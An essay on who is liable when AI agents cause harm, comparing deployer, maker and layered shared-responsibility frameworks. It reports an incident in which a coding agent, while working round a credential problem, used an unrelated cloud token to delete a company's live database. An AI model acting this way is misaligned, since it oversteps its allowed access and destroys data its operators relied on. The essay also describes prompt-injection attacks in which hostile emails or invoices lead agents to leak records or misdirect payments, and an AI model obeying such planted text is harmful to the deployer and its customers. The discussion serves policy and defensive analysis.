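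But makers also benefit from wide access, because an agent that can do more is easier to sell. Anthropic told NIST that much of the efficiency gain disappears if a person must approve every action, and that an agent meant to handle any task needs broad access. It also acknowledged that the market for agent tools currently rewards "shipping fast and connecting broadly". A maker that sells an agent on its wide access and then advises customers to keep access narrow is asking them to give up part of what they bought. The cyber agencies avoid this inconsistency by telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but that would rule out many uses that vendors promote.

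Makers can reply that they publish controls and that customers choose how to set them. Clinton describes the controls in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work:

- An administrator decides which connectors employees can use, and each employee then authorises their own account.
- The administrator can remove single actions from a connector, for example by allowing the agent to draft emails but not to send them.
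- In sessions that run on Anthropic's servers, connector credentials stay outside the sandbox, and the agent can send data only to approved destinations.
- One switch turns off the connectors for every user, including in sessions already under way.

A customer that has these controls and leaves everything switched on has little reason to complain about the agent's reach. But the controls have gaps. In July 2026, Anthropic's formal audit logs did not capture Cowork activity, so customers had to collect a separate stream of records. Customers also needed an Enterprise plan to set different limits for different groups of employees.

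Deployers also depend on makers to provide precise access controls. Anthropic says an agent that needs to read email may not need to read all of it, but that protocols vary in how well they support such limits. If the retailer's connector offered only full access to the customer database or none, the vendor's design would have helped to expose the 500,000 records. The retailer could still have refused to use the connector, but that would have been difficult if every competing product worked the same way.

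### One agent under two arrangements

OpenAI divides duties according to who runs the agent. If the agent is *enterprise-managed*, the customer manages the running software, the credentials and the access controls, while the model provider supplies the model's responses and processes the data it receives. If the agent is *platform-managed*, the provider also operates the harness.

Suppose the retailer wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. It could run the agent on its own servers or rent one from a platform.

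| Duty | The retailer runs the agent | A platform runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Run the harness and secure the servers beneath it | Retailer | Platform operator |
| Keep the agent separate from other customers' agents | Does not arise on the retailer's own servers | Platform operator |
| Protect the stored payment credential | Retailer | Platform operator, if it stores the credential |
| Decide which employees can start the agent | Retailer | Retailer |
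| Decide which suppliers it can pay, and how much | Retailer | Retailer |
| Decide which payments need a person's approval | Retailer | Retailer |

Suppose a malicious invoice causes the agent to pay a stranger's bank account. If the retailer granted a credential that can pay anyone, the retailer answers for the size of the loss under both arrangements. If a thief instead steals the credential from storage, responsibility falls on the retailer if it ran the storage, or on the operator if the platform did.

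The retailer might also have restricted payments to approved suppliers, but the platform let the payment through anyway. OpenAI says that a platform which stores or brokers credentials must protect them and enforce the access it provides, so this failure would be the platform operator's. The retailer has a duty to check that the restriction works, but it didn't grant the access that caused the loss. OpenAI's own division of duties therefore doesn't fully support its general statement that the deployer is responsible for the outcome.

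In a mixed arrangement, the retailer might rent the agent but keep the connector to its accounting system on its own server. OpenAI says the customer remains responsible for managing such a connector, even though the requests come from the provider's platform. Oracle divides responsibility similarly for agents in its online business software. It supplies platform controls, and customers govern the agents' data access, tool use and oversight requirements.

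Responsibility can be unclear inside the retailer as well. Clinton says that an employee who uses an agent at their own keyboard is accountable for the result, as with anything else done under their login. But accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent uses a person's delegated identity in systems the person isn't watching. For example, an accounts clerk's agent might pay invoices overnight, so the retailer needs to decide beforehand who answers for those payments.

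### Deployers without the skill to limit access

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body for developers of advanced models, notes that the potential damage from an agent "scales directly" with the trust and permissions its user has granted. This link between permissions and damage does not show that every user understood the permissions they granted, and the paper recognises that some users are more skilled than others. A bank has staff who can design narrow credentials, but a florist who connects an agent to the shop's inbox probably has no such staff.

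The same problem now affects individuals. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that the American banks Citi, PNC and Citizens tell customers they are liable for what AI agents do with their accounts.

OpenAI advises ordinary users to limit an agent to the data it needs, stay logged out when a task doesn't require an account, and check the details before confirming an action, though it accepts that this may not prevent every injection. Help Net Security passes on more technical advice for organisations with few resources, starting with automated tests that run whenever they deploy new software. Those tests could help a small software company, but not a business such as a florist, which has no software deployment process to add them to.

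Approval steps require less expertise, but they depend on people's attention. Anthropic warns of "consent fatigue", in which users get used to clicking through prompts, and the Frontier Model Forum says some approval steps may create only an illusion of oversight. Narrow credentials are more reliable because they work even when nobody is paying attention, but somebody has to set them up.

The best protection for small deployers is probably a product that starts with narrow access. The cyber agencies recommend safe defaults, including agents that stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. The maker can set these defaults once for every new customer, as with Snowflake's second login factor. A maker that leaves broad access on by default has a much weaker case that an inexperienced customer chose it.

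Sometimes nobody clearly chooses to grant the access that leads to the damage. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. While trying to get past a credential problem, a coding agent found a cloud access token in a file unrelated to its work and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. Brinsa argues that responsibility lies with the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. The token was within the agent's reach on the company's systems, but leaving a token in a file is carelessness more than a decision to let an agent delete a database.

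### Deciding on access without seeing inside the model

Even a skilled deployer can't inspect most of what it rents. OpenAI acknowledges that parts of an agent's infrastructure "may be opaque to the enterprise". Anthropic says there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection, and that companies test their own systems using their own methods and without independent verification.

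Makers can partly answer this by publishing test results. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Clinton says attack success rates keep falling as models improve but are not zero.

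These figures are useful to a deployer whose agent works in a similar setting, and they show why one overall safety score would be misleading. The retailer can learn less from them about its own combination of inbox, framework and database. A deployer can partly avoid the problem by assuming that an attack will succeed and limiting the agent's access so that the damage would be tolerable. But to judge whether wider access is worth the risk, it needs an estimate of how often attacks succeed, and the maker is usually better placed to provide one. Anthropic has asked NIST to support shared tests that resemble real deployments, because each realistic assessment now requires separate engineering work and such assessments are therefore rare.

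## The view that whoever made the flaw answers for the damage

A retailer that has lost 500,000 customer records can argue that its credential did no harm until a flaw in someone else's product let a stranger use it. On this view, the maker of the flawed product answers for the loss. The idea is much older than AI agents and comes from a long debate about ordinary software, whose makers have seldom had to pay when attackers exploit their mistakes.

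### A cost that falls on somebody else

The security technologist Bruce Schneier made a well-known case for this view in *Information Security and Externalities*, which he posted in 2007. He argues that a software company weighs the cost of secure code (more developers, fewer features, a later release) against what insecure code costs the company itself, such as repairs, bad press and lost sales. It leaves out what its customers lose in break-ins and spend on protection. Economists call such costs externalities because they fall on people other than the decision-maker.

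The losses of the retailer's customers are an externality in the full sense, because the customers had no part in the bargain the retailer made when it chose its connector. The retailer's own loss fits the term less well because it was part of that bargain, even if the bargain was a bad one.

The argument for moving the loss to the maker begins with who can remove the flaw with the least work. In 2021, users learned of a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging library then on as many as 93% of cloud servers. One US federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it, according to Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*. That is about 16 years of work for one person, spent on a mistake that the library's developers could have corrected once before release.

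Once software has been released, a fix helps only those who install it. Chong (2013), in *Bad Code*, a series of essays on software liability, writes that about 90% of successful exploits hit unpatched systems. The provider of a hosted AI model can avoid this problem by changing the model for every customer at once, but a retailer that runs an agent framework on its own servers has to install each new version itself.

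This view also depends on buyers being unable to judge security before they buy. Schneier writes that an average buyer can't tell a secure product from an insecure one with a "trust us" marketing campaign, so the market rewards new features and early release. Chong adds that defects often stay hidden until a product has become the standard, when customers find it hard to leave. Buyers of agents are in much the same position because they have no standard way to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection.

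Licences then remove much of the maker's reason to take care. Chong describes standard terms that free the maker from almost all liability. Customers must accept them to get the product, and US courts have generally enforced them. The conclusion is that the law should shift the loss back to the maker. Schneier accepts that makers would raise their prices, but points out that customers already pay for insecurity through break-ins, consultants and protective products, and that higher prices would at least pay for repairs.

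Schneier (2024), in *On Software Liabilities*, repeats an argument from 2003 that no one party should carry the whole liability, whether the software vendor, the attack tool's author, the attacker or the network's owner. He argues that courts already divide blame after car accidents and restaurant poisonings and could do the same for software.

### How the idea reached the White House and left it

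The security expert Dan Geer once preferred personal responsibility for internet safety to maker liability. Chong quotes him calling it "the worst choice, except for all the others". He feared that making software companies responsible would require a regulator like the one for food and drugs. But in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, his August 2014 address to the Black Hat security conference, Geer (2014) proposed a liability rule for developers. According to SFLC.in's *Dan Geer on cyber-security policy*, a developer that supplies complete source code and lets the customer disable any part of the program would owe no more than a refund. Any other developer would be liable for whatever damage its software causes in normal use.

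Geer's condition about disabling functions matters for agents because a customer who can remove a function can reduce the software's reach. Threatpost quotes him as wanting users to be able to "chop out bits of software they choose not to run". His rule gives the maker a choice between letting customers limit that reach and answering for the damage. The rule is harder to apply to a language model, since a customer could have every file that makes up the model and still be unable to find and remove its tendency to follow hostile instructions.

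Chong responded to the fear of ruinous lawsuits by arguing that lawmakers can adjust liability. They could impose stricter duties on software for aircraft than on video games, for example, or accept good development practices as a defence. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to draw up a national strategy, proposed a narrow form of liability, under which companies that assemble finished products would be liable for damage from incidents that exploited known, unpatched vulnerabilities.

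The Biden administration adopted the broader aim in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, says in the podcast interview *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024) that no earlier White House cybersecurity strategy had called for such liability. In a passage reproduced in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*, the administration promises to work with Congress on legislation that would stop makers with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract, set higher standards for high-risk uses, and create a safe harbour that protects companies from liability if they develop and maintain their software securely. The administration targeted companies that "fail to take reasonable precautions", as quoted by NCJA, so a flaw alone would not have made a company liable.

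In late 2025, Musser still described software makers as nearly immune from suits over financial losses, and saw no particular interest in the subject from the Trump administration. The administration released its cyber strategy on 6 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). The law firms Mayer Brown (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) contrast it with the 2023 strategy's plan to shift liability to software makers, and BISI's *Trump's Cyber Strategy* calls it a reversal.

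The new strategy does mention liability. Mondaq quotes its pledge to "streamline cyber regulations to reduce compliance burdens, address liability", and align regulators with industry. The pledge doesn't specify whose liability, but the context suggests that the administration wants to reduce companies' exposure. The European Union, by contrast, has imposed security duties on software makers by law.

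### One flaw and two deployers

The debate about software is mostly over whether the maker should pay. With agents, deciding how much the maker should pay is at least as hard, because the same flaw can cause a small loss at one company and an enormous loss at another.

Suppose a vendor's connector has a flaw that lets an outsider use whatever access the stored credential allows. Two retailers with 500,000 customers each use the connector to answer complaints. The first limited the credential to the records of the 2,000 customers with open complaints, while the second left all 500,000 records accessible. Attackers exploit the flaw at both, and each leaked record costs the retailer $10. The first retailer loses $20,000 and the second loses $5 million.

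| Rule | Vendor pays the narrow deployer | Vendor pays the wide deployer | Wide deployer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licence excludes all liability | $0 | $0 | $5,000,000 |
| The vendor owes the whole loss | $20,000 | $5,000,000 | $0 |
| The vendor owes what a well-contained deployment would have lost | $20,000 | $20,000 | $4,980,000 |
| The vendor owes that amount and half of the rest | $20,000 | $2,510,000 | $2,490,000 |

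There is a strong case for charging the vendor $20,000 at each retailer, because neither retailer could see or repair the flaw, and careful limits on access would not have prevented that part of the loss.

The other $4.98 million is harder to assign because either company could have prevented it. The vendor could have corrected the connector, at a cost that doesn't depend on how its customers set their credentials, which is a reason to charge the vendor for the whole loss. But the wide deployer could also have prevented it by copying the other retailer's settings. And because the deployer chose the credential itself, it can't say that it had no way to judge the risk before buying.

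Courts have separated losses in a comparable way for cars. Chong discusses *Larsen v. General Motors*, a 1968 case in which the company argued that it had no duty to build a crash-proof car. A US appeals court rejected that defense because the company could have designed the car to reduce the effects of a crash, and held it answerable for the injury its design added to what the collision would have caused anyway. The deployer of an agent is in the car maker's position, because the wide access it gives the agent adds to the harm from an event that someone else started.

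The loss in a well-contained deployment is therefore a sensible starting point for what a maker owes, but a court would have to decide what good containment would have been. It would have to judge that by the access the agent's task needed, which may be more than another company's agent had. If the second retailer's agent sent safety recalls to every customer, it needed to reach all 500,000, and the vendor would owe the full $5 million. The vendor should also owe more if it caused the wide access, such as by selling a connector that offered all the records or none.

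Dempsey expects similar work for software in general. Assured (2024) quotes him as saying that dividing liability between vendor and user will take a "fact-finding process that allocates responsibility between them". For an agent, the facts would include the permissions it had at the time and the narrower ones the product offered.

Unlike the retailers, the customers whose records leaked did not choose the credential, and each suffers the same harm whichever company was careless. If the vendor owes only $20,000 and the retailer that chose the broad credential goes bankrupt, most of that retailer's 500,000 customers will get little or nothing. A limit on liability that is fair between two companies can therefore be unfair to third parties, unless the law lets them collect in full from either company and leaves the companies to divide the bill.

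### What 123 articles said about users

Writers on software liability have paid limited attention to this problem. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reviewed 123 articles and other pieces published between 1967 and 2023. The researchers found 171 pieces through an expert's keyword searches and a working group's reading list, then dropped those that were inaccessible or off the subject. Two people recorded whether each remaining piece endorsed, criticised or only mentioned various features of a liability regime.

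Only 40 of the 123 articles raised the idea that rules for makers should take account of what users do. Nine endorsed it, two criticised it and the other 29 took no clear position. Both criticisms were more recent than any of the endorsements, but two articles are too few to show a change of opinion.

The reviewers' main example of user behaviour was patching, which raises the question of whether a maker should remain liable after releasing a repair that the customer didn't install. Keeping the maker liable gives it more reason to ship secure code in the first place, while ending its liability gives customers more reason to install repairs. Wide access raises a similar question at an earlier stage, because the retailer granted its credential before anybody knew of the flaw, whereas a customer can neglect a patch only after the maker has issued one.

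Hamin and colleagues warn that their sample may not represent the whole literature and that coding the articles involved judgement. Some of their comparisons also add up to 171 articles instead of 123, apparently because they include articles the team had set aside. The counts are better evidence that writers neglected users' behaviour than of how experts are divided on it.

The review also helps explain why people might disagree about the two retailers. Fifty-six of the articles endorsed compensating harmed users as a goal, 41 endorsed getting vendors to improve their security, and 25 endorsed both. Someone concerned mainly with compensation will be drawn to making the vendor pay for the whole loss, because that is simple and the victim gets paid, while someone more concerned with security also has to consider the deployer's behaviour.

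### Losses too large to predict or insure

Makers object that they can't plan for losses that depend on what thousands of customers do. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, explains why such losses are an unusually serious danger for software. Every customer has the same code, so one flaw can harm all of them at once. Financial losses spread to people who never used the product. And a few companies dominate many software markets, so the bankruptcy of one can leave its customers less secure. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 caused about $10 billion in losses without any attacker.

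Insurance covers only part of such a risk. *Software Liability and Insurance* (Woods, 2024) notes that technology companies can buy cover for errors in their products. But when attackers exploited Progress Software's file-transfer software, the breach affected more than 40 million people, and the company had a $15 million cyber-insurance policy, or less than 38 cents per person affected (Dark Reading, *Software Security*).

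A legal cap on damages is an obvious reply, but Musser shows that it is difficult to design. The Solarium Commission proposed a cap of 15% of the maker's annual revenue without making clear whether it applied to each claimant or to all of them together. If 425 large companies could each claim up to the cap, the maker might owe

425 × 15% = 6,375% of its annual revenue.

If the cap covered everyone together, the first claimants to win might take all the money. Musser suggests letting the maker move all the claims into a single class action, where a court would divide a fixed share of the maker's profits among everyone harmed.

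Limiting the vendor's liability to the loss in a well-contained deployment would also help. Suppose 10,000 retailers use the flawed connector, each has granted it access to 500,000 records, and attackers reach them all. A vendor that owed the whole loss would face 10,000 × $5,000,000 = $50 billion. If it owed each retailer only $20,000, it would face $200 million. That could still ruin a small vendor, but the vendor could estimate it in advance from the product's intended use and its number of customers, without knowing how much access each customer had granted.

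Musser also considers limiting who can sue. After a blackout in New York, the state's highest court held that the electricity company owed a duty of care only to those who had a contract with it, so a tenant who fell on the dark stairs could not sue, though a landlord who paid for the supply could have. Under a similar rule for agents, the retailer could sue the model provider but its customers could not. This would make the provider's liability easier to predict, but it would exclude the people with the best claim that someone else's decisions had harmed them.

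### Flaws in free software

Log4j is good evidence for correcting a flaw at its source, but it is free, open-source software, as is the framework in the retailer's agent. If volunteers had to pay for the losses of every company that uses their work, many of them would probably stop publishing it.

Supporters of maker liability largely accept this. Nine of the articles in the Atlantic Council review discussed open-source developers, and none wanted liability to cover them. Hamin and colleagues add that liability could discourage people from contributing security fixes, and that a court would struggle to choose among the hundreds of contributors to some projects. Chong argues that users of open-source software have "both the cake and the recipe" and can inspect or change the code themselves. A bank with its own programmers can do that, but the option would be little help to a business without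 any, such as a florist.

Hamin and colleagues would instead require companies that sell software to take care over the free code they include. A company that sold the retailer a finished agent would then answer for the framework inside it. But the retailer in the opening example downloaded the framework directly from the volunteers, with no seller in between. Under Geer's rule, it could claim only a refund of the price, which was zero. Deployers that assemble free components themselves would therefore bear the resulting losses, even under a view meant to hold the maker responsible.

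### Dempsey's floor and safe harbour

Few people want even paid makers to be liable for every flaw, since nobody can write perfect software. In *Standards for Software Liability* (January 2024), Dempsey asks how insecure a product must be before its maker should pay. He rejects existing guidance on secure development as the minimum standard because it mostly concerns process. He told Pell that a developer can set weak security requirements for itself, meet them all and still ship insecure software.

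Dempsey therefore begins with a minimum standard that rules out well-known flaws makers know how to avoid, such as default passwords and path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates file names to reach restricted files. The non-profit organisation MITRE already keeps a list of common software weaknesses, which had 934 entries when Dempsey spoke. He would have the US cybersecurity agency CISA select those definite enough to serve as law. A maker that shipped a product with one of these flaws would be almost automatically liable for the resulting harm.

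For flaws above the floor, courts would use the product liability test of whether the maker passed over a reasonable alternative design that would not have cost much more. The safe harbour would protect makers that had followed sound development practices, such as automated testing and tracking the origin of components, but still missed a hard-to-detect flaw. It would not excuse flaws on the list.

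In *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, Steven Lipner (2024) agrees that end users are badly placed to carry the burden but thinks lawsuits are the wrong remedy. He would rather have makers disclose how they develop their software. Disclosure could help buyers compare products, though it would not compensate anyone for a breach.

Dempsey would also limit liability to flaws that someone exploits and that cause harm, to discourage people from searching for bugs to sue over. Musser objects to limiting liability to security flaws, because that would exclude CrowdStrike's faulty update, which did as much damage as a major attack. Likewise, if the retailer's agent emailed 500,000 records to the wrong person with no attacker involved, the retailer would have no claim under a law that covered only exploited vulnerabilities.

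Some flaws in agents fit Dempsey's scheme well. A connector with a password written into its code would fall below the floor, and its vendor should pay. Prompt injection fits less well. It is as well known as the flaws on his list, but the list covers mistakes that makers know how to avoid, and they don't know how to eliminate prompt injection. The safe harbour doesn't fit either, because he designed it for hidden flaws, and every model provider knows about prompt injection before release.

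That leaves the test of a reasonable alternative design. A court could ask whether the provider had neglected training or safeguards that competitors used at modest cost, or whether a platform could have made an agent get approval to send out customer data once it had read a stranger's email. If no affordable alternative would have stopped the attack, the maker would not be liable under this test, and the retailer would bear the loss though it did nothing to create the flaw.

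## The view that each layer answers for its own controls

A third view, which comes from cloud computing, is that each party answers only for the controls it operates. Assigning the whole loss to one party leaves out either the flaw, if that party is the retailer, or the credential, if it is the model provider. Three organisations published versions of the third view for AI within a month of one another in 2026.

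### Five layers and eight roles

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which the coalition's governing board approved on 26 May, divides an AI system into five layers and the parties around it into eight roles. CoSAI starts from layers because companies organise their staff differently, but the layers depend on one another in the same way everywhere. For example, an application needs a platform to run on, no matter who owns either.

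| Layer | What it covers | Roles | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Company policy, industry rules, training of users | AI system user; AI system governance | The retailer |
| Information | The data the system draws on and how sensitive it is | Data provider | The retailer |
| Application | The software that joins the model to data and tools | Application developer; agent platform and framework provider | The retailer's engineers and the framework's volunteers |
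| Platform | The infrastructure that runs the model and the agent | AI platform provider; AI model serving; agent platform and framework provider | The model provider and the retailer, each for the servers it runs |
| Model | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider | The model provider |

One party can hold several roles, as the retailer does. The vendor that sold the retailer its connector is harder to classify, because none of the eight roles describes a company that only makes tools. The closest role is the agent platform and framework provider, whose duties include connecting other services securely.

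CoSAI's main rule is that each component should have "exactly one accountable party". It expects that without such a rule, the model provider would blame the customer's configuration and the application team would blame the model, while nobody contained the incident. Most of its charts therefore list one accountable party for each item and mark the others as responsible for doing the work, supporting it or not involved.

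The rule does not hold for highly autonomous agents. CoSAI grades agents from L0 agents, which only supply information, to L5 agents, which make decisions across several fields on their own. If a person approves or supervises the agent's work, the application developer is accountable for its behaviour. From L4, where people step in only for exceptions, the agent platform or framework provider shares that accountability.

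Suppose the retailer requires an employee to approve everything its agent does (L2), then drops the requirement because it slows the work down. Under CoSAI's scheme, the framework's volunteers would become partly accountable for the agent's behaviour because of a decision they may never hear about.

### A chatbot that exposes personal data

CoSAI works through a case very close to the retailer's. A prompt injection gets past the guardrails of a customer-facing chatbot, which then reveals personal data from a connected database. CoSAI assigns accountability as follows:

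- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud or platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as isolating one customer's processes from another's.
- The application developer answers for guardrails, for checks on input, and for access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
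- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding which of it the chatbot could access, and having procedures for incidents.

After the breach, CoSAI would have the parties ask "which layer's controls failed, and who owns remediation for each?" That question is useful early in an incident because the developer can cut the chatbot's connection to the database, and the model provider can start addressing the attack, before anyone decides who was at fault.

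The platform's isolation would probably have made no difference to this leak, because the chatbot used a connection that its own operator had given it. Isolation would matter if the attacker tried to move from the chatbot into another company's systems. Any of the other three parties could have prevented or limited the loss.

The developer's and deployer's duties overlap the most. Suppose the retailer had hired a software firm to build an agent that could answer complaints, without mentioning data, and the firm had connected the entire customer database. The retailer would have failed to decide what the agent may read, and the firm would have failed to build a limit. CoSAI's rule still holds if read strictly, because deciding on a limit and building one are separate activities with one accountable party each, but two companies would then be accountable for the same 500,000 exposed records.

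### Who limits the credential

Four published schemes can be compared on a single duty, limiting what a tool's credential can open.

A credential for a database connector falls under two categories in CoSAI's charts, and each makes a different party accountable. For identity and access management, the deploying organisation is accountable and the platform provider does the work. For plugins and data connections, the application developer is accountable and the deploying organisation does the work. This overlap causes trouble when a software firm builds the retailer's agent, but not when the retailer builds its own, because the retailer is then both the deploying organisation and the application developer.

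The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), released on 22 June, builds on a catalogue that divides 247 control objectives among five roles: the cloud provider, the model provider, the orchestration service provider, the application provider and the customer. The alliance considers that division insufficient for agents, which can delegate work to other agents and use other organisations' tools. It therefore maps the controls to a ten-layer design for agents and adds an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability, even when another party operates the control on the credential.

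The Frontier Model Forum makes deployers responsible for least privilege, isolation, monitoring and logs. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant it. The forum also lists the companies that provide tools and harnesses among those who share responsibility, but it only describes what they supply and assigns them no duty. If the retailer's connector offers access to all the records or none, neither the forum's list nor CoSAI's eight roles clearly makes the vendor responsible for that limitation.

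Microsoft's general model for AI has three layers: platform, application and usage. Under this model, security duties generally rest with whoever performs the task, although a provider may offer some controls as settings. Microsoft puts identity and access controls in the usage layer and the inspection of plugins and data connectors in the application layer. A customer that builds an application on Microsoft's AI platform is responsible for securing both the application and its use, according to Microsoft's e-book on the subject. Microsoft separately advises customers to give agents short-lived tokens of limited scope.

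| Scheme | Who answers for limiting the credential | Who else has a part |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | The deploying organisation for access management, and the application developer for data connections | The platform runs the identity system, and the agent framework supplies a way to set permissions |
| Cloud Security Alliance | The agent's owner, for all the agent's actions | Five supply-chain roles divide the individual controls |
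| Frontier Model Forum | The deployer | Users grant and revoke permissions |
| Microsoft | Whoever performs the task, which is the customer if it builds its own application | The provider may offer controls as settings |

All four schemes leave the deployer with much or all of the duty, which is close to the view that whoever grants access answers for the damage. Microsoft and the forum's members sell models or platforms, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The schemes differ more over the application's builder. CoSAI holds the builder accountable for data connections even when another company deploys the application.

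### The party best placed to act

A chart of who operates each control doesn't explain why that party should operate it. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, suggest a reason that could also guide liability: responsibility should fall on the party best positioned to prevent, monitor or control the risk. They are concerned with people who let an agent act inside their accounts on a shopping site or social network, and they propose that certified agents should have protected access to such accounts. They divide primary responsibility among four parties:

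- The agent's provider answers for actions outside the scope the user authorised, for unsafe automation under its control, and for missing logs.
- The host platform, where the user has the account, answers for negligence in basic authentication or interface security, and for shutting out certified agents unfairly.
- The account holder answers for intentionally authorising a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, misusing a compliant agent for unlawful acts, or knowingly overriding required warnings.
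- The certifier answers for grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, and for letting its standards fall out of date.

Suppose a shopper lets an agent buy printer paper through an account at a retailer's web shop, and a malicious product review causes it to order a television as well. The agent's provider would answer for the television because the order went beyond the task. The shopper would not, despite having granted the access, because account holders don't answer for honest mistakes about permissions. Several American banks tell their customers the opposite. The principle can still assign the retailer more responsibility than the shopper for granting broad access, because a company with engineers is better able to design a narrow credential.

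However, "prevent, monitor or control" can apply to three parties. In the hostile email example, the model provider could have made the attack less likely to succeed, the framework could have flagged an unusual run of database queries, and the retailer could have narrowed the credential. Zhang and Xu's mathematical model deals with who should control access to accounts. They acknowledge that it does not produce a unique liability rule, so they are proposing their division of responsibility, not deriving it from the model.

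*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study of British and European regulation that Microsoft helped to fund, adds what each party knew to the test. It proposes allocating responsibility by what each party contributed to the risk, knew about it, controlled and could have prevented, while leaving the regulated company that uses the agent primarily responsible. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, and the company using the agent has the opposite problem. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or may not realise that it has created a risk.

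Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, divides responsibility differently, using what he calls the Downstream Principle. He argues that nobody can make a promise on another party's behalf, so whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. On this view, the model provider answers for accepting a prompt and the agent's integrator for acting on the model's reply, while the tool's configuration determines whether a request gets through. He holds the owner ultimately responsible for the agent.

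Burgess's principle clearly identifies who had the last chance to refuse, but it is less fair to a party that had no way of knowing it should. The retailer's agent could have declined to act on the model's reply, but it could not reliably detect that the instruction was hostile. The principle works better for the credential, because the retailer did not need to know anything about the attack to refuse a connector that gave access to every record.

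### When several controls fail together

The layered view runs into difficulty when more than one control fails. In the example of the agent that a software firm built for the retailer, the model follows the hostile email, the firm's guardrail misses the request for other people's records, and the retailer has never restricted the data. The leak again costs $5 million.

Any one of the three controls could have prevented that loss. If every party owed the loss that its own control would have prevented, the three would together owe about

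3 × $5,000,000 = $15,000,000

for a loss of $5 million. Somebody has to scale the shares down. Equal shares would be about $1.67 million each. A court might instead charge the party that could have acted most cheaply, which here is probably the retailer, or the party that departed furthest from normal practice. CoSAI's framework identifies all three failures but gives no reason to prefer one of these divisions, and each division would also give the parties different incentives.

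In *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025) separate two easily confused methods of attribution. Attribution by role uses a chart to assign each party its part in a task before anything goes wrong. Attribution by cause starts with the damage, and in its negligence-based version, responsibility depends on whether a party caused the damage and whether the consequence was reasonably foreseeable. CoSAI's charts use the first method, but a claim for compensation usually needs something like the second. The model provider, for instance, could foresee that some injections would succeed, but perhaps not that this customer had connected 500,000 records.

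A chart also cannot assign every failure to a single component. Reed and colleagues point out that a risk can arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and stay hidden until the system is in use. The Frontier Model Forum describes a well-known example that practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. The retailer's database connector, inbox and outgoing email might each work as their makers intended, yet together they let a stranger request and receive records.

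A layered scheme can deal with this by treating the combination as a separate component. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for the application's design, which would cover the decision to join the three. That is a sensible place for the duty, but it makes whoever assembles the agent responsible for much more than their own code.

### Where developers think their job ends

A chart also depends on people accepting the duties it gives them. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people working on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. They generally accepted that AI could cause harm but saw dealing with it as somebody else's job, almost always at another point in the chain.

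One engineer had used an open-source framework and existing models to build machine translation demonstrations. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework, which others had written, and expected the next engineer to know about bias in the translations. "The final responsibility lies at the client's side", he said, meaning the client who deployed the service. Another participant compared his work to making equipment for a pipe factory whose pipes might become gun barrels.

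Widder and Nafus attribute this attitude largely to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it encourages developers to treat whatever happens outside their module as outside their job. The researchers judged that the interviewees believed they were stating facts rather than evading blame.

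The study predates current agents and dealt more with harms such as bias than with security. Its participants came partly through existing contacts and referrals, so the results can't show how common the attitude is. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still cites it for its warning that developers who look after only the parts they control may ignore harms elsewhere.

That warning applies especially to layered frameworks, because assigning each component one owner could confirm each developer's belief that the rest is somebody else's concern. CoSAI addresses this with duties that cross the boundary. A model provider must document weaknesses for those who build on its model, and an agent provider must supply monitoring that the application developer can configure. These duties work only if the people downstream read the documents and use the settings. A model card that warns of prompt injection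 would have helped the retailer only if it had changed how the engineers chose the credential.

### Operating duties and the bill

Supporters of the layered view can reply that it was never meant to decide who pays. CoSAI states that its framework does not define the consequences of a failure and leaves liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and company policy. It advises organisations to settle consequences in their contracts with each supplier, using the framework's assignments as a reference.

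The reply is sound but limited. Someone has to rotate stolen credentials and shut down a compromised agent long before a court can divide the loss. The framework also asks for evidence that controls work, which for agents at L4 and above includes regular permission reviews, complete action logs, and tests of the off switch every month or after each deployment. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, warns that poor record-keeping makes failures hard to trace and produces a "nobody's fault" environment. Good records would at least give the retailer, the software firm and the model provider a shared set of facts when they dispute who is responsible.

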